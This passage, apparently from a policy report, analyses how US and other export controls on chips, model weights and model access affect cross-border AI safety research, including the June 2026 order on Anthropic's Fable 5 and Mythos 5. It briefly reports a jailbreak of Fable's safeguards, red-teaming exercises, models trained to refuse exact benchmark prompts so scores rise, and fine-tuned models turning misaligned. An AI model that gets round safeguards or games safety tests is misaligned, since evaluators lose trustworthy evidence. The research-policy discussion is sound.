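Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's TPP of 15,800 gives about 760 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP, so its figure is the same. For the B200, the figure is about 330 chips.

Chips rarely run at full speed, since they spend time waiting for data. If 760 H100s average 40 percent of their maximum for 30 days, they perform:

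760 × (990 × 10¹² operations per second) × 0.4 × (2.6 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

The rule limits how much computing power customers can use at once, but not how long they can use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that calculate as fast as the H100. On 760 of these chips, the same training would take about five months. A developer could therefore train a model that was strong two years ago without reaching the limit, which leaves a lot of room for studying existing models.

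Published safety research has used much less:

- *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2022 Stanford study, ran a broad set of tests that covered bias, toxicity and disinformation as well as accuracy. The open models in the study took about 19,500 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips. A cluster at the limit could do this in about eight hours.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on its Gemma 2 models. This took over 20 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3, or roughly 6 × 10²² operations, which a cluster at the limit would finish in two and a half days.
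- *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that models trained further on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One of them had 32 billion parameters. If each example was 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), one training run took about 10¹⁸ operations, or less than an hour of a single H100's time.

Evaluations have become more demanding since 2022, because models now work on long tasks as agents. But even 10,000 tasks of a million tokens each would take only about 8 × 10²⁰ operations on an open-weight model that uses 40 billion parameters at a time. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at 10 percent of maximum speed, a cluster at the limit would finish in about three hours.

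Some safety research could exceed the limit. A team might want to train several large models from scratch to see whether leaving out dangerous material makes them safer, or study how a leading model changes during months of training. Some proposed laboratories would build their own frontier models, which would take far more than 760 chips.

As Morrison Foerster describes the rule, the 760-chip limit applies to what a data center provides to all its customers from the listed countries combined, not to each project. If a Chinese university needed 50 chips for a joint benchmark and chose a data center where ByteDance already rented 740, the operator would need a license and might turn the university away instead. Research teams can avoid this by choosing a host with few Chinese customers. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 chips about as fast as the H100, so it could give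 Chinese partners up to about 14 percent of its capacity without a license under this rule.

### Hosting a project in Singapore

Singapore seems a natural host for research between rivals because it has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities. The November rule makes this harder. Its license requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil applies to any quantity and also covers transfers to a new user within one of those countries. A public institute in Singapore would need a license to receive even one server of H100s from an American supplier, or to buy a used one from a local company.

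Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this license. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the exemption depends on monthly reports. A Singaporean institute could therefore rent chips from an American cloud company's data center in Singapore and invite Chinese partners to use them, if the data center stayed below the 12,000,000 limit. This would work for most evaluations. But the institute would depend on an American company for computing power, which weakens the main reason for choosing a neutral host.

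The institute could also apply for its own chips through a supplier. The stated concern is that somebody will divert chips to China, so a publicly run laboratory with good physical security should have a better case than an unknown trading company. A project that planned to give Chinese institutes access would still need a strong justification.

A laboratory in Britain or Switzerland can generally import chips without a license, unless its parent is in a D:5 country, because BIS has formally withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for chips worldwide. The Secretary of Commerce could change that by adding countries to the list of five. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under the export rules, so even a friendly government has reason to watch how its data centers are used.

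### Rules that apply to any amount of computing

A project that stays below 12,000,000 TPP may still need a license. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warns that people may need one if they know that someone will use an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in a D:5 country or Macau. This can apply to a company that supplies chips for training the model and to a data center that starts using its existing chips for that purpose.

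The controls can also apply to Americans who only provide help. If the Boston researcher advises a Beijing institute on fine-tuning a model and knows that a Chinese military intelligence service will use it, the advice may require a license even if the work uses only one Chinese-made chip. Ordinary research with a civilian university does not trigger this requirement. But researchers cannot avoid it by deliberately not asking who will use the model, so an institute with both civilian and military departments is a risky partner.

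Tests for dangerous capabilities require particular care. Evaluators sometimes train a model further to see how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. This work should not in itself count as a weapons use, because its purpose is to prevent such weapons. But a Chinese partner that kept the retrained model could put it to another use, and BIS can add a foreign organization to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons programs, even if the organization has broken no rule.

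### Which projects can go ahead

The chip rules place few restrictions on projects between Boston and London. The partners can buy their own chips or share a cluster of any size, as long as they do not provide large amounts of computing power to organizations from D:5 countries.

The chip controls also permit a good deal of work with Beijing. Each side can run a shared benchmark on chips it already has, and the Chinese partner can rent a modest number in Britain or the United States for evaluations, fine-tuning or interpretability. The partners still need permission to use the model they want to study, and for closed American models, getting permission is likely to be harder than getting chips. A project in Singapore, or one that uses licensed H200s in China, faces more paperwork and less certainty about what it can publish.

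The November rule matters most for joint training of large models outside the United States. BIS could license such a project, but a team cannot count on a license before BIS decides. Sending a Chinese partner chips faster than the H200 is close to impossible.

The limit on remote access does not help verification research that needs chips to experiment on. A team developing a sensor for AI servers might need only two H100s, one in Boston and one in Beijing, but an exporter needs a license to send even one H100 to China. The partners would do better to use chips already in China, or to develop the sensor on older chips that the controls do not cover.

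## When does sharing model weights or model access count as an export?

Emailing a closed model's weights from Boston to London is an export under American law, but as of December 2026 no general rule requires a license for it. It is less clear whether an American company exports anything when a researcher in London sends a question to a model whose weights stay in the United States. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated this as an export, and two of the world's strongest models went offline as a result, but the legal question is still open.

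### The weights control that BIS never enforced

BIS first tried to control model weights in general in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting any fine-tuning. A cluster at the limit of the November chip rule, about 760 H100s, would need roughly ten years to perform that many operations.

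BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. It accepted that better measures might become available, and noted that developers of closed models were already getting more capability from the same amount of compute. One weakness of the rule was therefore that an efficient developer could build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

An American developer would have needed permission to send covered weights to any other country. BIS was so strict because a terrorist group that obtained one copy could use the model permanently. It planned to refuse most applications, except those for 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan. Organizations headquartered there could receive weights without applying if they met certain security requirements. Switzerland was not among the 18, so BIS would normally have refused to license weights for a "CERN for AI" based in Geneva.

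The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. A French developer that used Nvidia chips could have needed US permission to send its own model to a partner in Brazil.

BIS left open weights out of the control, partly because they allow small research groups to study safety. It also left out any closed model less capable than the best open one, so the control would have covered less as open models improved. Researchers could also have fine-tuned an open model and kept the new weights private without falling under the control, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a higher limit in some cases. The Gemma Scope project used less than a three-hundredth of the lower limit.

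The license requirement also did not apply to deemed exports to people who worked for an organization headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. A Chinese citizen employed by an American developer could therefore have worked on its most advanced weights, but a visiting scholar still employed by a university in Beijing would not have qualified for the exemption.

The rule put no new limits on people abroad who used closed models through apps or programming interfaces (APIs). BIS wanted to control where the weights were, and expected foreigners to keep querying the models.

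Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS formally removed entry 4E091 only on November 19, 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, though people often describe the AI Diffusion Rule as rescinded from the time of Kessler's instruction.

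Export rules now appear to allow an American developer to send closed weights to a civilian university abroad, even in China, if neither the recipient nor the intended use triggers a license requirement. Developers are unlikely to do this, because the weights are their most valuable property.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, 2026. Its sister model, Mythos 5, had weaker safeguards. Within days, officials learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak".

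*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which could make a cyber weapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

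At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a license before it gave any foreign person access to either of two models. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

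Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- A section of the EAR that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

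Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. But it found no precedent for using a country-specific provision to restrict all foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* makes a similar point about the form of the order. Commerce has often sent is-informed letters to chip companies, but they usually concern specific customers in China. A letter about a threat from Chinese military intelligence would not normally restrict Canadians' use of a chatbot.

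In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

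Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, a second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of named organizations and their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, although it had the stronger safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

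Kessler defended the procedure before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July, testifying that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is also part of Commerce.

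This explains the use of the EAR provision better than the use of the 2018 act. The House members asked specifically about the act's process for emerging technologies, which a general description of how BIS sends letters does not cover.

Kessler also said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with a June 2 executive order. That order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It did so without an export order, so a foreign researcher can lose access to a model even if nobody invokes export law.

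### What foreign researchers and defenders lost

The order did not distinguish between allies and rivals. The London and Beijing researchers would both have lost access, as would a German on a temporary visa in Boston. Britain's AISI also counted as foreign, even though it had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, and the EU lost it days later. The order also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries, who can use such a model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The first stage of the recovery did not help those defenders because all the organizations on the June 26 list were American. Anthropic began arranging access for international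 partners only after the withdrawal.

Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Under the Diffusion Rule, those employees could have worked with the weights themselves.

More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order in a June 14 open letter, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Chatham House and Axios describe lost access, but neither identifies an attack that defenders failed to stop or a study that researchers had to abandon. The models were available again within three weeks, and Anthropic's older ones had remained available.

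The damage to trust may last longer. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would help a joint project more than a contract with Anthropic could, because the company had to comply. A guarantee would still need an exception in American export law, or at least a promise from Commerce not to send a letter.

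In an August letter, five senators asked the administration whether it intended to again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how it would avoid disrupting access for allied users and for foreign employees who posed no risk (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers toward Chinese open-weight models.

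### Is answering a query an export?

Suppose the London researcher asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a program. The model processes the prompt on a server in the United States and sends back a few paragraphs of text. The researcher never receives the weights, the model's design or its source code.

BIS's earlier position suggests that giving remote access to a model is not an export of the model. In its opinions on cloud services, BIS treated the provider as selling a service, as long as the provider did not send controlled software or technology abroad. The question put to BIS (2014) was particularly close to the Fable case, because a company asked about an online store where customers could use all of an application's features in the cloud without downloading it. DeButts (2014) concluded from BIS's answer that providers could offer such services across borders without an export license.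 Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

The wording of the EAR also favors this view. As the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not "release" it, and without a release there is no deemed export. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Sharing object code with a foreigner in Boston is therefore not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

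The government's argument would probably also rely on reconstruction. In "distillation", someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to behave like it. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, Commerce could argue that access to it amounts to receiving the technology. This argument has some force against a company that sends millions of queries, but very little against an evaluator who sends a few thousand. Developers can also limit how many queries each user sends.

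Rozenshtein suggests a different basis for control. An answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be controlled technology, and that answer does leave the country when someone in London receives it. This seems to be the government's best argument, but it supports requiring a license for particular answers, not for every conversation a foreigner has with the model. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that Lutnick's order named the models but did not mention individual outputs. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick also did not identify any controlled item whose development or use required the models.

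The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items in addition to their export. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins described the bill as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

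BIS's conduct since June also suggests caution. It could have relied on the broader theory behind the June order to declare remote access itself an export in its November chip rule, but it chose not to.

The better reading of the published rules is that an ordinary query does not export the model. But the published record shows no court endorsing that reading in the Fable case, and Lutnick's withdrawal, only a week after Legion LegalTech sued, removed the most urgent reason for a ruling. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so a company that receives another letter will probably comply before contesting it.

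The argument that access is only a service weakens as researchers see more of the model. If the weights stay in Boston but an interface shows the London researcher the model's activations and gradients, those numbers leave the country, and they may reveal something about how the model works. BIS's cloud opinions dealt with customers who used a program, not customers who examined its inner workings. A project that needs internal access therefore has more reason to ask BIS for advice before it starts.

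BIS could also replace letters with a published control. Mayer Brown points out that the EAR have a temporary category for emerging technologies, 0Y521, in which BIS could list models above a stated level of capability. Researchers would then know in advance which models needed a license, though the control could still be as strict as the June order.

### What other governments control

A joint project also has to follow the law of each partner's country. China has a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and in August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including systems that recommend content based on personal data. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the app's recommendation algorithm could go to an American buyer.

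The Chinese rules cover transfers through technical cooperation as well as trade and investment, so a Beijing institute may need a license to share a restricted technique with a partner in Boston. The Chinese side must also get preliminary approval before substantive negotiations over restricted technology, which could delay a project before the partners have agreed on what to study.

China has also used its technology laws to scrutinize a company that had left the country. Manus, which makes AI agents, was founded by Chinese engineers and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. A research partner in Singapore may therefore need to check where its technology was developed.

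Yet China has let its companies publish the weights of some of their best models. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defense think tank RUSI. For a joint safety project, the openness of these models matters more than the catalogue, because the partners can study them without asking a Chinese company to transfer anything privately.

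The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation controls listed goods, software and technology. Its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU. That is broad enough to cover a download of listed software, but it is similarly unclear whether it covers queries to a model. In November 2025, the EU added some advanced computing hardware to its list, but not AI model weights. National authorities can still require a license for an unlisted item if, for example, it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

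Britain has its own list, based largely on the same international agreements, and likewise had no entry for model weights in 2025. Britain also controls unlisted items for certain military uses, and in 2022 it extended this control to China. So a British laboratory could share an unlisted safety tool with a civilian university in Beijing, but would need a license if it knew that the Chinese military would use the tool.

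Neither the EU nor Britain has a general equivalent of the American deemed export rule. Britain instead vets many foreign students and researchers before they arrive to work on sensitive technical subjects, but exempts citizens of the EU, the United States and several other allies. The Chinese researcher might need this clearance to join a laboratory in London, even if the project exports nothing.

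## What can researchers publish and share without a license?

Researchers can exchange most AI safety findings across borders without a license, because the EAR do not apply to published information or to the results of research that scientists intend to publish. These two exclusions can protect a project better than a license would. BIS can impose a new license requirement by letter, as it did on Anthropic in June 2026, but only on items subject to the EAR, and an openly published paper is not subject to them. The exclusions help much less with tests that researchers have to keep secret.

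### Published information and fundamental research

The first exclusion is in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. Unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on an open website or handing it out at a conference open to the public is enough. The exclusion also lets authors send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organizers, as long as they intend to make it public if it is accepted. The Boston researcher can therefore email a draft meant for publication to a co-author in Beijing.

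The second exclusion, for fundamental research, covers results that nobody has written up yet. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston can therefore discuss unpublished results with the rest of the lab without causing a deemed export.

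The EAR definition does not mention universities, so an AI company's research can qualify too. The ITAR definition, which Oklahoma State University quotes, is similar, except that it applies to university research.

The US government adopted the principle behind the exclusion in 1985, the year it argued with universities over Soviet and Chinese users of supercomputers. Under that policy, quoted in UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if national security requires control over it.

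### How a project loses the exclusion

The fundamental research exclusion covers a project's results but not its inputs. If a chip company lends the team a controlled design, showing it to the Beijing researcher may require a license even if the team will publish everything it learns.

Research also loses the exclusion if a sponsor can block publication. Suppose an American developer pays the three researchers to test its model. The research keeps the exclusion if the contract only lets the developer check the paper for confidential information it gave them or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If the contract lets the developer suppress embarrassing results, the researchers are not free to publish, and what they tell one another about the results becomes subject to the EAR. The exclusion applies again once the restriction expires or the developer lifts it.

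Government reviewers can cause a similar problem. The EAR allow for prepublication review by the US government but don't mention foreign governments. An Anglo-American project could therefore lose the exclusion under a contract that gave Britain's AISI the final say over publication, even if AISI only wanted to remove dangerous details.

Researchers can also lose protection through their own caution. BIS notes that results become subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. If a team publishes a paper about a new jailbreak but withholds the prompts that make it work, the exclusion covers the paper but probably not the prompts. LBNL's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, guidance from a US national laboratory, warns that a project also loses the exclusion if it accepts citizenship-based restrictions on its members. A project that agreed to bar Chinese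 citizens could then have to check what it shares with its British members too.

A team that loses the exclusion is subject to the usual export checks, but it does not automatically need a license. Much of what safety researchers produce would then be EAR99, which usually needs no license even for export to China.

Some institutions advise more caution than the regulations seem to require. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the exclusion does not cover research outside the United States, but the EAR provision contains no such limit. *Resources for SRAs* also rules out collaborations with listed parties. That is sensible for organizations under financial sanctions, but too broad for organizations on the Entity List, which restricts items subject to the EAR.

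### Four things a team might share

Neither provision mentions AI evaluations, so researchers have to apply the general wording. Three common cases are fairly easy:

- A paper about a model's failures is excluded if the authors are free to publish it. They can discuss it with foreign colleagues and reviewers beforehand.
- Inspect, AISI's software for building and running evaluations, has been open source since 2024. Anyone can download and change it, so it counts as published. A private add-on, such as a simulated company network for hacking tests, does not become published just because it runs on Inspect.
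- A public benchmark is excluded for the same reason as Inspect. The doubtful cases are benchmarks with conditions attached. If the authors choose who may download the questions, or forbid users to pass them on, the questions may not be available "without restrictions upon further dissemination".

Neither exclusion applies to a private test set on biological or cyber weapons, because its owners do not intend to publish it. Its classification therefore depends on its content. Multiple-choice questions about textbook virology are unlikely to need a license. A reference answer that explains how to produce a listed pathogen could be controlled technology, and a working attack on a power company's software could fall under the controls on hacking tools. Sending biological test content to London would normally be easier than sending it to Beijing because Britain, unlike China, belongs to the Australia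 Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological weapons.

Unclassified information posted on an open website is generally outside the EAR, but emailing it privately to one trusted colleague instead may require a license. The rules therefore give researchers no reason to share only with trusted colleagues, although doing so would be much safer.

Researchers can get around the problem by testing for something less dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) contains several thousand public multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid releasing sensitive or export-controlled information, the questions cover knowledge that is only close to what a weapon-maker would need, and experts filtered them. Partners anywhere can use the set, but it measures dangerous ability only indirectly, because a model that knows the background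 facts may still be unable to guide someone through making a weapon.

### Benchmarks that already cross borders

AILuminate is probably the most developed international safety benchmark. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that also runs speed tests for AI chips, released it in December 2024. The working group that built it included staff from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and researchers from Stanford and Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands.

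The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and weapons of mass destruction. Other AI models judge the answers. MLCommons then compares the chatbot's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system based on small open-weight models. A chatbot is rated "excellent" if it gives unacceptable answers to fewer than one prompt in a thousand, "very good" if its share is less than half the reference system's, "good" if its share is near the reference system's, and "poor" if its share is more than three times as high.

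None of the first systems was rated excellent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's small Gemma 2 were rated very good, OpenAI's GPT-4o was rated good, and the largest model from the French company Mistral was rated fair. These grades are based on answers to single prompts by models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how today's agents behave during a long task.

MLCommons added a French version of its test in February 2025 and a trial version in Chinese that May. It worked on the Chinese version with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up to develop AI testing. The partnership produced a Chinese-language test without requiring an American organization to send anything sensitive to an institute in China.

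Singapore has also brought Chinese participants into its own tests. In late 2024 its media and technology regulator and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence asked more than 350 people from nine Asian countries, including China, India and Japan, to provoke culturally biased answers from four models. These were two American models, Claude and Meta's Llama, along with Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, and Singapore's SEA-LION. More than two-thirds of the successful attempts were in regional languages rather than English. Participants may have tried those languages more often, so this does not prove that the models were more biased in them. But the exercise found stereotypes that an English-speaking team in California would probably have missed, and the questions involved no weapons knowledge. In 2025 Singapore and Japan led a ten-language test by government institutes, which found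 safeguards somewhat weaker outside English.

This is the easiest joint work to defend under export law because the partners need local knowledge more than secret technology, and they can publish the method.

### Why some questions have to stay secret

A public benchmark becomes less informative as developers train on it. Sometimes they do so by accident, because the websites they collect as training data include the questions and answers. A developer can also train a model to refuse the exact prompts in a safety test. The score then improves, but the model may still answer the same requests when they are reworded.

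In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in mathematics. They wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that better reproduced the old problems word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that they had memorized part of the test. The strongest models showed little sign of this, so contamination does not make every public score worthless. The researchers kept the new problems private so that models would not memorize them too.

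AILuminate uses both kinds of test. Developers can practice on one set of 12,000 prompts, but MLCommons bases the official grades on another 12,000 that it keeps hidden. Export controls probably don't cover most of these prompts. A hidden set on weapons would raise the licensing question again, even if the partners never exchanged a file, because testing a model means sending it the prompts. If an American tester queries a model on a server in Beijing, the prompts go to China, and the model's operator can record them. The test is then no longer secret, and export controls may apply to it.

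Open-weight models solve most of this problem. The American tester can download a Chinese model, run it in Boston and send Beijing only the score. The Chinese side cannot do the same with a closed American model, but it could send its own secret questions to Boston if Chinese law allows. Or each country could write a hidden test in its own language, using a published list of hazards and a common grading method. The scores would be less comparable, because one side's questions might be harder, and each side would have to trust the other's marking. The partners could check each other's marking on a smaller public set of questions.

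### The NeurIPS sanctions clause

Institutions can easily restrict more than the law requires, as an error by NeurIPS showed in March 2026. NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, is run by a foundation in California. On March 23, it published a handbook for its 2026 meeting. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organizations.

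The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several lists. The Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list contains people and organizations with whom Americans generally may not deal at all. Another list contains companies that Americans are only barred from investing in, including Huawei and the Chinese AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. An investment ban is no reason to refuse to review a company's papers, but anyone who followed the link would have thought these companies were excluded.

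The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, responded on March 25. It called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers and threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported. On March 27 the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, stopped funding travel to the meeting. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS reversed the policy later the same day and limited the restriction to the SDN list, as in earlier years. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and apologized.

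The US government had settled a similar question in 2004. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the Treasury first told journals they needed permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, then reversed its position and let an American engineering society continue to review and copyedit papers from Iran, Cuba and Sudan. NeurIPS had therefore applied a stricter rule to Huawei than the Treasury applied to authors in Iran.

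The reversal did not end the dispute. CAST's *Statement* (2026) also said that CAST would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST had kept this position and was asking organizers of Chinese conferences how to make their conferences more competitive. A Chinese scientist who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS said many colleagues would not submit papers because they feared it would look "politically incorrect". AI collaboration between China and the United States had already peaked in 2019, according to an analysis of 1.4 million publications cited by The Wire China, so the episode made an existing decline worse.

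But Chinese researchers are still involved in NeurIPS. Its organizers include people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Tie-Yan Liu, head of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited talk in Sydney on December 8. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu is the first person from a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue.

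IJCAI, a general AI conference, provides some indirect evidence. CCF had downgraded it from its A list to its B list, which can affect promotions at Chinese universities. Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting in Germany, over 60 percent of the total, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. But a lower ranking is a weaker deterrent than a call for a boycott. German visa refusals seem to have kept more Chinese researchers away than the ranking did.

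NeurIPS has still not made its rule clear. By November, it had cut the handbook's section on eligible institutions to a link to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury runs the SDN list. A Huawei researcher who wanted to submit a safety paper would learn more from the conference's apology than from the handbook.

### An exemption for security flaws

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem when export controls covered the information they needed to fix flaws. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that succeeded COCOM, agreed to control tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade a device's defenses and then extract data or run an outsider's instructions. The states wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

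But the new entry also covered technology for developing intrusion software. To fix a flaw, engineers often need to know exactly how an attacker could use it, and the same information can help someone write the attack. When BIS proposed rules to apply the control in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands of export licenses to report and discuss flaws. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a Tokyo phone-hacking contest where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can repair them. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to its partners to renegotiate the control.

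In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted two activities from the control on technology. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analyzing the flaw with them. "Cyber incident response" means exchanging the information those people need to deal with an attack. The exemption depends on the recipient's role and the purpose, so a researcher can use it to explain a flaw to a foreign manufacturer but not to sell the same explanation to a spyware company. The United States adopted the control and the exemption in 2021, and they took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original mistake.

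This exemption already helps some AI safety work. If the Boston researcher finds that an attacker can take over a Chinese company's AI agent through a software flaw, explaining the flaw to that company should count as vulnerability disclosure. Reporting a jailbreak is less clearly covered, because the software may be working as designed even when the model gives an answer it was trained to refuse. A finding that the model can help someone make a pathogen is even less likely to qualify, because the exemption covers only technology related to hacking.

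No government appears to have formally proposed an equivalent for AI safety findings. Longpre and colleagues came closest in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), where they asked developers to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. That promise would protect researchers from the developers but not from BIS.

An AI version of the Wassenaar exemption could let researchers tell a foreign developer or a government testing institute how a model failed and how to prevent it. It would be harder to write than the original because a software flaw usually becomes less dangerous once users install a fix, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the model that produced them. The exemption could therefore cover the type of request, the safeguard that failed and the proposed remedy, while the model's full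 answer stayed under the ordinary controls. Developers could repair many failures with that information alone, but for the others they would have to reproduce the dangerous answer themselves.

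## Can governments still test frontier models together?

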